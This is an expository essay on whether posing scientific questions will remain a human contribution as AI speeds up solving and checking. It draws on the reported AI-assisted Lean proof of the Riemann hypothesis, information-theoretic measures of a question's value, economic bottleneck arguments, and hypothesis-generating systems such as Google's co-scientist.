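# Question formulation as a human role in AI-accelerated science

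## What it means to pose a scientific question

Question formulation is the part of research in which someone notices that something needs explaining, states a question about it, and chooses that question over others. Answering the question is a separate task, though the same scientist has often done both. Psychologists who study creativity make roughly the same distinction between problem finding, which means discovering or constructing a problem, and problem solving, which means answering a question that someone has already stated. The distinction now matters in practice because AI systems answer many scientific questions quickly and cheaply, and many scientists say that the human part of research will be to decide what to ask.

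The starkest example is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes it as the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

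"Asking the question" covers at least four different acts, and Riemann performed only some of them. It is still roughly fair to say that he asked the question and that a machine did much of the answering 167 years later.

### Four acts under one name

Other people did most of the noticing behind Riemann's paper *On the Number of Prime Numbers less than a Given Quantity* (1859). In the decades before it, Carl Friedrich Gauss and others had counted primes. Gauss had also guessed that a number of about the size of x has roughly a 1 in log(x) chance of being prime, as the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Riemann's 1859 manuscript* explains. Counts up to three million followed the smooth curve that this rule predicts, but with many small fluctuations around it. Riemann's paper mentions that the thickening and thinning of the primes had already attracted attention, and that nobody had found a law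 behind it.

Noticing that a question is worth asking is easy to underrate, because everyone can see an oddity once someone has pointed it out. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) places the bottleneck of science, the stage that limits its overall pace, at this step. The oddity is often a conflict between things already on record. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) lists some typical forms: a claim that meets a counter-claim, a result that depends on one method, and a premise that nobody has tested. Einstein's route to special relativity began with a contradiction between how classical mechanics and Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism treat light. Noticing also takes some scepticism. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) warns against building a research programme on a surprising signal that disappears once someone recalibrates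 the instrument.

Riemann's own contribution was to state the question. Euler had observed that the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … equals a certain product over all the primes, so the sum carries information about them. Riemann treated this sum as a function of a complex number s, the zeta function, and extended it to values of s for which the original sum does not converge. He then derived a formula for the number of primes below x. In that formula, each nontrivial zero of the function (a value of s where it equals zero, other than the negative even numbers) adds a wave to the smooth curve, and together these waves make up the fluctuations that people had noticed. This turned the question of why the primes bunch and thin out into the question of where the zeros are, which has a definite answer that a mathematician can set about finding.

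*Discovery Foundation Models* describes a researchable problem as having six parts: an object of study, a scope, a scale, the conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold, the things one can observe, and the relation or mechanism that remains unknown. Different ways of filling in these parts call for different work. Suppose a drug does well in one hospital and badly in another. One researcher may treat this as a failed prediction and build a better model of who responds. Another may treat it as a question about causes and run a randomised trial. A third may suspect that the two hospitals measure recovery differently and check their forms. If the third is right, the other two projects will be a waste of money.

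The check of the Riemann proof shows that stating a problem is separate from solving it. The Lean and Mathlib communities had four criteria to satisfy. The first was that the formal statement of the hypothesis be the right one, which did not depend on the proof. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted that statement beforehand, and two independent software tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. A proof checker can establish that 17 million lines prove a given sentence, but people had to read the sentence and judge whether it means what mathematicians have meant since 1859.

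Posing a scientific question also involves choosing it as one to pursue, which Riemann did not do with the question he asked. After what he called "some fleeting futile attempts" at a proof, he put the search aside because his next objective did not require one. Later mathematicians made the hypothesis a central open problem, meaning a stated question that a field knows to be unanswered. Alpöge, who had hoped since student days to work on it, chose it again in 2026.

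Philosophers of science call this stage pursuit. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, distinguish pursuit, the decision about which ideas to work on, from the generation and acceptance of ideas. They suggest that pursuit may be where AI matters most and where people have looked least. Pursuit requires research taste, the ability to judge which questions and ideas will prove worthwhile. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, describe taste as a sense of where questions come from, what makes them timely and how they fit into a field's development, and wrote in June 2026 that AI systems lacked it. They also called the state of the art in AI problem solving limited. The autumn's proofs have made that assessment out of date, but they are evidence about solving problems and do little to change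 the claim about taste.

The last of the four acts is proposing a hypothesis. Riemann wrote that it was "very probable that all roots are real", which in modern terms means that every nontrivial zero has a real part of 1/2. A zero anywhere else would add a larger wave to the count of primes, so the hypothesis limits how irregular the primes can be. Riemann was guessing at the answer to the question of where the zeros are. Burtsev and colleagues define a conjecture as a plausible answer to a well-posed problem, and on that definition the problem has to come first. Strictly, then, hypothesising belongs with problem solving. In practice, a good guess often replaces the question that prompted it, and few people after 1859 asked where the zeros were in general rather than whether Riemann was right.

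Claims about what machines can and cannot do depend on these distinctions. A program that produces a thousand hypotheses about a protein someone else chose has not shown that it can choose proteins itself. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that current AI scientists rely on human judgement to select problems. MatterGen, one of the systems it discusses, generates candidate materials, but a user must first specify the property they should have.

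*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which offers guidance for AI-assisted work in information theory, proposes three grades for an AI system's part in posing a question. In the lowest grade, a person supplies the target theorem or problem and the system looks for a solution. In the middle grade, a person supplies a domain or a first question, and the system proposes a subproblem or reformulation that materially changes the direction of the work. In the highest grade, the system itself identifies the question from broad guidance about the field and gives a substantive account of why it is new and why it matters. Producing a near variant of a human problem does not count, and neither does supplying a motivation after the fact. The Riemann hypothesis as a target falls in the lowest grade. The work within the project is harder to grade, because a proof of that length contains many subsidiary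 questions and only a careful record would show who posed each one.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) makes similar distinctions for laboratory science on a scale from 0 to 5. Ross King's group built Adam, a robot that in the 2000s formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran the experiments to test them. At level 3, a system runs its own experiments within a question people have fixed. At level 4, it formulates subsidiary questions within a broad domain people have set, and at level 5 it identifies important problems without people. In August 2026, King thought that existing systems rarely decided for themselves which problems are important.

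### What makes a question good

King also says that a useful scientific question is unresolved, answerable, specific, consequential and worth the resources needed to answer it.

A question can seem unresolved to the person asking it when a neighbouring discipline has already settled it in different words; King notes that relevant findings very often go unread for this reason. Whether a question is answerable depends on the instruments available. Ting and colleagues observe that progress in astronomy is limited mainly by the ability to collect observations, so a question can be unanswerable for decades and then become routine when a new telescope opens. If no available experiment could settle the question as framed, *Discovery Foundation Models* recommends changing what one observes or narrowing the claim, which means restating the question.

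Riemann's question was specific, unlike the puzzlement that came before it. But specificity is also the easiest quality to achieve in a question. Anyone can ask how many primes lie between 4,000,000 and 4,000,100. That question is specific and can be answered in a moment, but it interests nobody because the answer has no important consequences. *From Formulation to Articulation* treats explaining why the answer would matter as part of formulating the problem. The Riemann hypothesis had an unusually good explanation, since, as Williams reports, mathematicians had written hundreds of papers and books on what would follow if it were true.

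The remaining factor is how much time, energy and money a question takes to answer. Ting and colleagues quote the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who complained that "proposals for hypotheses inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while testing each one takes so much of all three that economy must override every other consideration. If Peirce was right, cheap AI labour changes which questions are good ones, because it reduces the resources needed to answer them. Projects that would have taken a doctoral student three years become reasonable to try. Ting and colleagues welcome this but worry that scientists' criteria for what to pursue, which are largely tacit, can drift toward whatever AI makes easy without anyone having decided that they should.

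One safeguard is to assess the two considerations separately. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* describes a protocol that ranks questions once for scientific priority and again for priority of execution, so that an important but difficult question isn't lost among easy ones. The paper opens with a question the mathematician Richard Hamming used to recommend to scientists, "What are the important problems of your field?" Hamming's question concerns scientific priority, although most people organize their working days by priority of execution.

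### Two ways to put a number on a question

Two of the marks, being unresolved and being consequential, have mathematical counterparts.

Expected information gain measures how much uncertainty an answer removes on average. Let θ stand for whatever the asker is unsure about. The uncertainty about θ is its entropy, H(θ), which one computes by taking each possible value, multiplying its probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding up the results and reversing the sign. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The expected information gain of a question is then

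H(θ) − E[H(θ | answer)],

the uncertainty before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it. A closely related quantity appears in Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, under the name of Bayesian surprise. That is the size of the change in a person's beliefs when one particular observation comes in. Average it over all the answers that might come in, weighted by their probabilities, and the result is the expected information gain.

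Value of information measures how much better a decision the asker can make with the answer than without it. It equals the expected payoff of the best action given each possible answer, averaged over the answers, minus the expected payoff of the best action available without the answer.

If a question has two equally likely answers, and nobody will do anything differently whichever is true, the answer provides 1 bit of information but has no value for decisions.

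Question B is whether a drug is harmful. The probability that it is harmful is 0.1, so the uncertainty is only about 0.47 bits. Treating a patient has a payoff of +10 if the drug is safe and −200 if it is harmful, and not treating has a payoff of 0. Without the answer, treating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the best choice is not to treat, for a payoff of 0. With the answer, the doctor treats only if the drug is safe, and the expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the answer is worth 9. Answering question B provides less than half as much information as answering question A, but B is the only one of the two worth paying to answer, if the trial costs less than 9.

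The two measures can move in opposite directions even for a single question. If the probability of harm rises to 0.5, question B carries a full bit of information, but its value drops to 5. This is because the doctor was already not going to treat, and the good news that would change the doctor's mind is less likely.

Neither measure suits every purpose. Value of information suits a health service deciding which trial to fund. It looks too strict for much of basic science, since nobody can say what decision a result about distant galaxies would improve, and counting only foreseeable decisions would rule out most of the field. Information gain is too lenient, because it rewards trivia. In IBM's Chef Watson project, which used a computer to invent recipes, engineers scored each dish for Bayesian surprise and for how pleasant it was likely to taste, and looked for dishes that did well on both.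 It is hard to find a scientific counterpart to the taste score. Krenn's SciMuse project asked more than a hundred research group leaders to rate how interesting they found AI-generated research ideas. Even with more than four thousand rated ideas, Krenn and Champion report that they cannot yet explain what makes an idea interesting.

To compute either measure, a person must already have a list of the possible answers, with a probability for each. But the hardest questions in science are hard because they add a variable or concept that was not on any list.

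Before Riemann, a careful statistician studying the prime counts could have listed various smooth curves, given each a probability, and worked out which further counts would best discriminate between them. No entry on the list would have mentioned the zeros of a function of a complex variable. An idea missing from the list has no probability, and evidence cannot give it one, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the entries that are there. The statistician could add an entry for "something else" and give it 10 percent, but that entry makes no predictions, so there is no way to calculate how a given experiment would change its probability. King makes the general point that scientists can discover only what their language can represent.

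It is debatable how fundamental this limit is. King also notes that computer programs can represent arbitrarily complex models, and in principle a list of all possible programs would leave out nothing computable. But nobody can compute over such a list, so in practice every researcher, human or machine, works with a short one and sometimes has to rewrite it. King traces attempts to automate this rewriting back to Douglas Lenat's programs AM and EURISKO, from the 1970s and early 1980s, and considers the central challenge, building a machine that transforms its own representational language, still unresolved.

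The numbers can be a poor guide to what a field cares about, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true. If their confidence was 99 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the answer "true" or "false" was worth about 0.08 bits, less than a fifth of the value for question B. They prized the problem anyway. Part of the reason, according to the mathematician Terence Tao, whom Williams quotes, is that a proof seemed certain to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. They hoped to learn something that neither listed answer contained. Williams adds that it is impossible to say so far whether Alpöge's proof supplies it, because the proof is long and rough. Ting and colleagues revive a distinction that Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, drew between well-structured and ill-structured problems.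 A problem is well-structured when its goal, methods and test of success are clear, and ill-structured when someone must formulate it before any solution can begin. The two measures apply to well-structured problems, but much of question formulation is ill-structured.

### Four views of who will ask

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what happens to question formulation as AI improves. Some expect that when answers are easy to get, good questions will be scarce and humans will supply them. Others expect machines to pose good questions too, and to take over this part of research along with the rest. A third group fears that people who leave the solving to machines will lose the ability to ask good questions. Ting and colleagues, for example, warn that scientists might lose the expertise that problem finding requires. Still others hold that people should choose the questions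 no matter what machines can do. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) takes this position, recommending that a named researcher be accountable for every question pursued and have real authority to reject an AI system's proposals.

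## The case that questions become the scarce human contribution

The idea that good questions become more valuable when answers are easy to get is older than today's AI systems. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer at the magazine Wired, argued for it in *Science is expanding our ignorance, not answers* (2014), with Google's search engine in mind. Kelly observed that every answer in science tends to raise two or three new questions, so ignorance grows faster than knowledge. Meanwhile, answers were becoming almost effortless to get. Kelly concluded that really good questions, those that lead to further questions, would be scarce, and that people would be better than machines at asking them "for a long time". Kelly's slogan was "Machines are for answers; humans are for questions." Some copies of the piece now have "AI" wherever Kelly said "Google", and Kelly applied the argument to AI in *With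 AI, Answers Are Cheap, But Questions Are The Future* (2017).

On the blog The Technium, Kelly writes that good questions will literally cost more than good answers. This is hard to test against prices because few people sell questions, and a buyer who has heard a question no longer needs to pay for it. But some prominent researchers now say that the question is the most valuable part of their work.

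Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued at a congress on AI scientists in October 2026 that a good question is now worth more than the ability to carry out the work. According to 吴 (2026), in *人工智能拥有答案，而人类需要提出好问题* ("AI has the answers, and people need to ask good questions"), Levitt now leaves routine work such as coding and summarising to six AI agents. He compared research to ants looking for food, where perhaps one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Many ideas used to stall because nobody knew how to test them or because a test would have taken decades. AI makes the attempts faster and cheaper, so Levitt expects the best scientists to be the ones who ask the best questions.

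张 (2026) reports in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* ("AI is deeply changing how research is done") that Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, also holds that posing the question is now the most valuable part of research. The article's own reasoning is that in open-ended research, someone first has to decide what to ask, which recalls Herbert Simon's point about ill-structured problems.

The argument can also be made without economics. In *Asking Good Questions Is Harder Than Giving Great Answers*, the historian Cohen (2025) describes trying the 16 history questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI systems, and getting one right. Cohen objects that doctoral-level work consists less of answering such questions than of asking uncommon ones. James Johnson's book *Listening in Paris*, for instance, grew out of wondering why concert audiences, once rowdy, fell silent. Cohen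 had assumed that they had always been quiet, and an examiner who assumed the same would never have set the question.

In *As Answers Get Cheaper, Questions Grow Dearer*, an essay in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Choudary and Van Alstyne (2025) propose that when something scarce becomes abundant, one should look for whatever is scarce next. Their example is nineteenth-century painting. Once cameras could produce accurate likenesses cheaply, painters gained little by producing better ones, and the Impressionists turned to light and subjective experience, which early cameras could not capture. The analogy is loose, because a camera replaced the painter's skill at likeness and didn't need a painter, whereas a system that answers questions still needs someone or something to ask them.

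Choudary and Van Alstyne also explain why good questions might become rarer just as people need them more. A language model's answers are usually plausible, and people tend to stop asking when an answer feels good enough. The essay cites research suggesting that AI assistance raises call-centre workers' productivity by 14 percent on average but may cut an inexperienced entrepreneur's profits by 10 percent. Its explanation is that call-centre questions have unambiguous answers and business questions often don't.

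On this account, theory helps researchers keep asking questions. In the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis suspected that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" from autopsies to the maternity ward, and asked them to wash their hands. His theory led him to focus on hands before anyone had data on germs. But the case illustrates the role of checking as much as asking, because Pasteur's evidence that germs cause disease came only decades later.

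### The economics of complements

The economic argument is about complements, which are goods that people use together, so that more of one raises the value of the other. When printers become cheaper, for example, people buy more of them and want more ink. The price of ink then rises if ink is hard to make, but hardly changes if any chemical firm can make it. Questions and answers are complements almost by definition, since an answer has to answer something. So if answers become easy to produce and good questions stay hard to supply, good questions become more valuable.

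In research, however, somebody also has to check the answers. Suppose posing a project's question takes 5 days, solving it takes 60 and checking the result takes 35. The table shows what happens as AI speeds up one stage after another.

| | Posing (days) | Solving (days) | Checking (days) | Total (days) | Posing's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 60 | 35 | 100 | 5% |
| Solving 100 times faster | 5 | 0.6 | 35 | 40.6 | 12% |
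| Solving and checking 100 times faster | 5 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 5.95 | 84% |
| All three 100 times faster | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 1 | 5% |

If solving becomes a hundred times faster, the whole project becomes only about two and a half times faster. Checking then takes up 86 percent of the time, so a research manager looking for the next improvement would start there rather than with the questions. Posing questions takes most of the time only if checking also becomes much faster. Its share reaches half when checking is about eight times faster, and 84 percent when checking is a hundred times faster. If machines can also pose the questions a hundred times faster, and just as well, that share falls back to 5 percent.

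The argument that easy answers will make questions the scarce human contribution therefore needs two more premises. Checking answers must also become easy, and machines must not pose questions as well as people do. Kelly asserts the premise about machines outright. Levitt comes close to asserting the one about checking by saying that AI frees ideas that used to stall at the testing stage.

Days are a crude measure of value, since five days spent on the wrong question can waste the other 95. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model the output of research instead. They divide research into four stages and write a team's productivity as

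ω = α × β × γ × δ,

where α is productivity in generating questions, β in generating ideas that might answer them, γ in designing things to test, such as a molecule that might bind to a certain protein, and δ in testing.

Because the four terms multiply, improving one stage raises the value of improving the others. If AI makes design a hundred times more productive, becoming 10 percent better at generating questions yields a hundred times as many extra discoveries as it would have before. Questions gain value in this sense, which fits Agrawal's remark. But becoming 10 percent better at testing yields the same gain, so the formula doesn't imply that questions matter more than the other stages.

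The model also leaves out the quality of questions, which is what Kelly and Levitt care about. α is only the probability that the team comes up with a question in a given period. Because α cannot exceed 1, a team that already has a question in four periods out of five can gain at most 25 percent by raising it.

Multiplying the stages may also overstate the gain from easier solving. In the formula, a hundredfold improvement at one stage makes the whole team a hundred times more productive, but in the project above the gain was only a factor of two and a half. Agrawal and colleagues themselves warn that a bottleneck at any stage can hold back the rest. They also discuss the "weak links" models of the economist Chad Jones, in which the slowest-improving tasks limit total output. Jones calculates that even infinite automation of all cognitive labour, roughly a third of the economy, would raise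 output by only 50 percent. The arithmetic is similar to the project's. When a third of the work is removed, two thirds remain, so the same effort goes 1.5 times as far. A project that cannot finish until the last experiment is done seems closer to Jones's model than to a product of four terms.

### Whether checking is becoming cheap

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages such as experiments and data collection.

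The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but they spent part of that time checking its output. Of those who saved time, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of the saving on checks and 46 percent spent more than a quarter, according to Codreanu, whom Hall quotes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

These figures suggest that checking has not kept pace with the rest of research, but Hall notes that the team recruited the scientists through online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users. The figures also don't show whether the backlog grew because scientists have more good hypotheses or because they have become less choosy about which ones to keep. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, although Codreanu suspects that many are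 worth considering.

How quickly and cheaply results can be checked depends heavily on the field. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that in mathematics and in the search for better computer programs, a machine can verify a candidate solution at negligible cost, often immediately. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question. Checking an AI system's output can also require knowledge of the field. 张 describes a molecular geneticist at Stanford who gave an AI system called Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows. The system at first ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. It found a previously unnoticed feature of cancer cells only after the geneticist corrected this.

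Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect the cost of generating a hypothesis to approach zero, while the cost of testing it physically will probably stay high unless someone invests heavily in scientific infrastructure. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug in the United States has roughly doubled every nine years, a trend known as Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). AI might make some trials harder to run if it leads to treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, because each trial would have fewer people to recruit from. Simulations can weed out weak candidates before physical testing, but they often only roughly approximate what happens in a body or a battery.

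Checking does not have to stay expensive. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. But the fall came from better sequencing machines, which a system that only reasons faster does not supply. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

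### Mathematics, where verification is nearly free

Mathematics should be the easiest case for the scarcity argument, because a computer can check a proof. The Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day. Three months earlier, Tao (2026) had argued in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that verification is only one of the steps a proof must go through before it contributes to the field.

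Tao divides problem solving into five stages. Someone generates a proof, and a person or proof checker verifies it. Someone then writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it. The community digests and accepts the result, largely through refereeing and publication. Finally, mathematicians work it into the standard theory of the subject, usually with a better proof and connections to neighbouring results. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable.

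Journals, prizes and promotion criteria developed in an era of what Tao calls proof scarcity. Tao expects AI to bring proof abundance, with a backlog of proofs at each later stage. Proofs are already cheap to produce. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, at least one system gave an acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Meanwhile, an online database of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős held dozens of AI-generated proofs, including a substantial number that no expert had volunteered to vouch for. Speakers at the congress where Levitt appeared complained, 吴 reports, that some AI models had produced large numbers of unverified, low-quality mathematics papers, harming young researchers in the same areas.

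Writing up proofs is a separate difficulty. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and rush through the new ones. Smoother prose would not entirely fix this, because the awkward passages in a human proof show the reader where the author struggled. Without them, a text can be hard to learn from even if it is easy to read. Tao expects AI systems to get considerably better at exposition, but he sees acceptance by the community as an inherently slow, human process.

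Tao proposes giving less credit for generating proofs, especially for being first, and more for exposition, refereeing and other work that helps people digest results. Tao also suggests that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, even if a computer has verified it. Posing questions is not on the list of work that deserves more credit. Tao's pipeline begins with open problems, and Tao takes their supply for granted, though Tao has warned elsewhere that they could run out. The omission is weak evidence, because the essay is about problem solving and deliberately leaves theory building aside. Still, Tao finds human understanding of the answers in short supply in mathematics, the field where results are easiest to verify.

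### Choosing from a long list

A defender of the scarcity view can accept all of this and reasonably reply that slow checking makes it more important to choose well what to check. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year. Before AI, its scientists thought of about 20 a year, one of which was good, and they tested them all. With AI they have 200, ten of them good. If they pick 20 at random, they will find one good hypothesis on average, as before, but if they pick perfectly, they will find all ten. The extra hypotheses help this laboratory only if its scientists have the research taste to choose better than at random.

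But the reply works only while checking is slow. If the laboratory could test all 200, it would find the ten good ones in any order. A wrong question would also waste less time. In the earlier project it could waste 100 days, but it would waste only about six if solving and checking were both a hundred times faster. Levitt's ants illustrate the difficulty, because a colony that can make a hundred attempts does not need an ant with good judgement.

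Easier testing therefore makes posing questions a larger share of the time a project takes, but it also reduces the value of choosing among questions already on the list. Noticing and stating new questions keep their value, because no amount of testing would have put the silent concert audiences on anyone's list.

AI may take over some of the choosing. In the interview with Gamble, Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help score hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. The hard part is deciding how much weight to give each. AI may already be affecting such decisions. In the survey, most respondents said AI had made research in their field broader and more ambitious, but nearly half said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work.

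### Whether people stay better at asking

The scarcity argument also requires that people remain better than AI at posing questions. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption. They suppose that good judgement across the full range of scientific tasks will remain hard for AI for about ten years, and they do not rule out that machines will eventually acquire it.

They also describe ways in which AI already helps to generate questions. In one, Ludwig and Mullainathan started from the finding that a defendant's appearance strongly predicts whether a judge will order detention before trial. They used an algorithm to alter mug shots so that release became more likely, then asked people what had changed. People said the faces looked better groomed and fuller. Few researchers would have thought to ask whether judges are more lenient toward people with full faces. The algorithm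 found the pattern, but people had to put it into words before it could be investigated.

Scientists' use of chatbots shows a comparable division of labour. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists exchanged with ChatGPT. Scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but when they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied it themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. This is evidence about scientists' habits and does not show that their questions were better than the ones ChatGPT would have proposed.

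The same caution applies to Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), an analysis of 207,000 research sessions. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gives the main figures. Researchers used Claude mostly for data analysis and writing, and much less for generating ideas and collecting data, the two tasks that 528 surveyed researchers ranked as most important. Researchers may be keeping the most valuable work for themselves, as the scarcity view would predict, but they may also have found AI poor at it or not yet tried it.

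The summary also includes scenarios, which are not meant as forecasts. In statistics and computer science, AI's present abilities would roughly double research output. Output would rise up to 15- or 16-fold if AI took over every non-physical step. Generating ideas is one of those steps, so the largest gains come in a scenario where people no longer supply the questions.

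## The case that machines will pose the questions too

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and predicted in his medal lecture that AI would soon be better than people at mathematics. According to Freiberger and Thomas (2026), in *ICM 2026*, Tsimerman expects AI to propose conjectures and insightful definitions, as well as proofs, within a few years. A new definition can make new questions possible, as Riemann's extension of the zeta function did. If Tsimerman is right, one premise of the scarcity argument, that people will stay better than AI at asking questions, is false.

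Tsimerman's confidence rests partly on how earlier doubts turned out. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* (2026), several mathematicians doubt that AI will be good at theory-building (coming up with new definitions and frameworks). Tsimerman replied that people had first said a machine that could talk would never do mathematics, and then that a machine that could win contests would never do research. This is suggestive, but someone can tell a machine whether its contest answers and proofs are right, which isn't possible for questions. Greg Burnham, who measures AI capabilities at the research group Epoch AI, thought in August that the evidence didn't settle whether AI would hit a ceiling on new ideas.

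A better argument explains how a machine could acquire research taste. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with the philosopher David Hume's idea that a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Scientists judge a piece of work by building on it or ignoring it, and their citations record these judgments. A model can learn from millions of papers to predict which ideas a field will value, and can then help to train another model to propose such ideas. On this account, human taste is scarce because each scientist needs years to acquire it and then has it only for a few specialities, whereas a machine can read papers from every field.

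In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026), a mathematician who works on the stability of black holes, calls Tsimerman's predictions irresponsible. He points out that papers record ideas only after someone has put them into words, and omit the thinking that led to a new concept. He also denies that mathematics is a closed system of established fields, each with its list of open problems, because new questions often come from outside, above all from physics. AI systems improve by pursuing an objective that people have specified, but nobody can say what objective would have led a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

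The point about missing thoughts is less damaging than it looks. A chess program can beat any grandmaster without having learned how grandmasters think, and a machine might likewise find good questions in its own way. The point about objectives is harder to answer. Tong and colleagues answer it by making the approval of other scientists the objective. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether predicted approval is a good enough substitute for whatever makes a question good.

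### How a machine arrives at a question

The most straightforward method is to search the literature for places where something is missing or doesn't fit. In *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) look for areas of mathematics in the state that tends to precede a famous conjecture. For example, an area may have a stable numerical pattern without a full explanation, or a formula whose main term is known but whose error size is not. Prime counting was in roughly this state when Riemann took it up.

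*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026) describes a search of this kind. An AI agent starts from one mathematics paper. It follows the paper's references back to earlier work and its citations forward to later work, and records each relevant theorem as a setting, a set of assumptions and a conclusion. It then compares the theorems and notes what changed from one to the next, such as a weaker assumption or a wider setting. When a series of changes points to a further step, the agent records that step as a candidate conjecture. It then searches again and discards the candidate if it finds that someone has already proved or posed it.

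The main theorem of one starting paper concerns the effect of relabelling finitely many positions in Wythoff Nim, a game in which two players take counters from two piles. An agent that was not told to compare theorems proposed studying the relabelling of a rectangle of positions in the same game. The agent that did compare them had found a similar theorem about a whole family of games related to Wythoff Nim, and conjectured that the phenomenon occurs for any finite relabelling of any game in the family. This is a real generalisation that a mathematician might have been pleased to think of, but it continues in a direction that two earlier papers had already taken.

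A second method is to generate many ideas and rank them. The best-known example is Google's AI co-scientist, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes as a group of agents built on its Gemini models. A scientist gives the system a research goal. One agent proposes hypotheses from the literature, and another groups similar ones to help keep the set diverse. A third reviews each hypothesis much as a journal referee would. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes by simulating a debate between scientists, and a further agent combines and refines the highest-ranked ones.

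The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) likens this ranking to Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the standard Elo formula, the probability that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A hypothesis rated 200 points above its rival should therefore win about 76 percent of the time. After each comparison the winner gains points and the loser gives them up, and more points change hands after an upset. In chess the ratings summarise games that somebody really won. In an idea tournament they summarise the preferences of the model that does the judging, so more rounds give a more accurate picture of those preferences without making them any wiser. The survey notes that the co-scientist is a rare case in which researchers went on to test some of the ideas in a laboratory.

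One of the co-scientist's successes concerned certain mobile pieces of DNA that carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance and turn up in a surprisingly wide range of bacterial species. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, which appeared in Nature in May 2026, reports that researchers gave the system minimal background and asked it to explain this wide range. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that the pieces of DNA interact with the tails of many different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and so reach more hosts. An independent experimental study, which had not yet completed peer review, had reached the same conclusion.

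This was a good hypothesis, but people had supplied the question. Someone had noticed the wide range of hosts, asked what explained it, and thought it worth a laboratory's time. The testers also knew that a biologist could answer the question, which scientists usually don't know when they choose one. Because a person supplied the target, this is the lowest grade on the scale in *From Formulation to Articulation*.

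Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, went a little further. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes how it combines agents for searching the literature with agents for analysing data to propose a hypothesis, suggest an experiment, interpret the result and revise the hypothesis. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that drug candidates from the two systems, for leukaemia and an eye disease, held up in tests on cells. According to Nature Asia, Robin also suggested follow-up studies of the underlying mechanisms, and these identified possible new drug targets. Robin therefore raised the subsidiary question of why a drug works, although people had chosen the disease. Both teams say that a scientist should always be involved.

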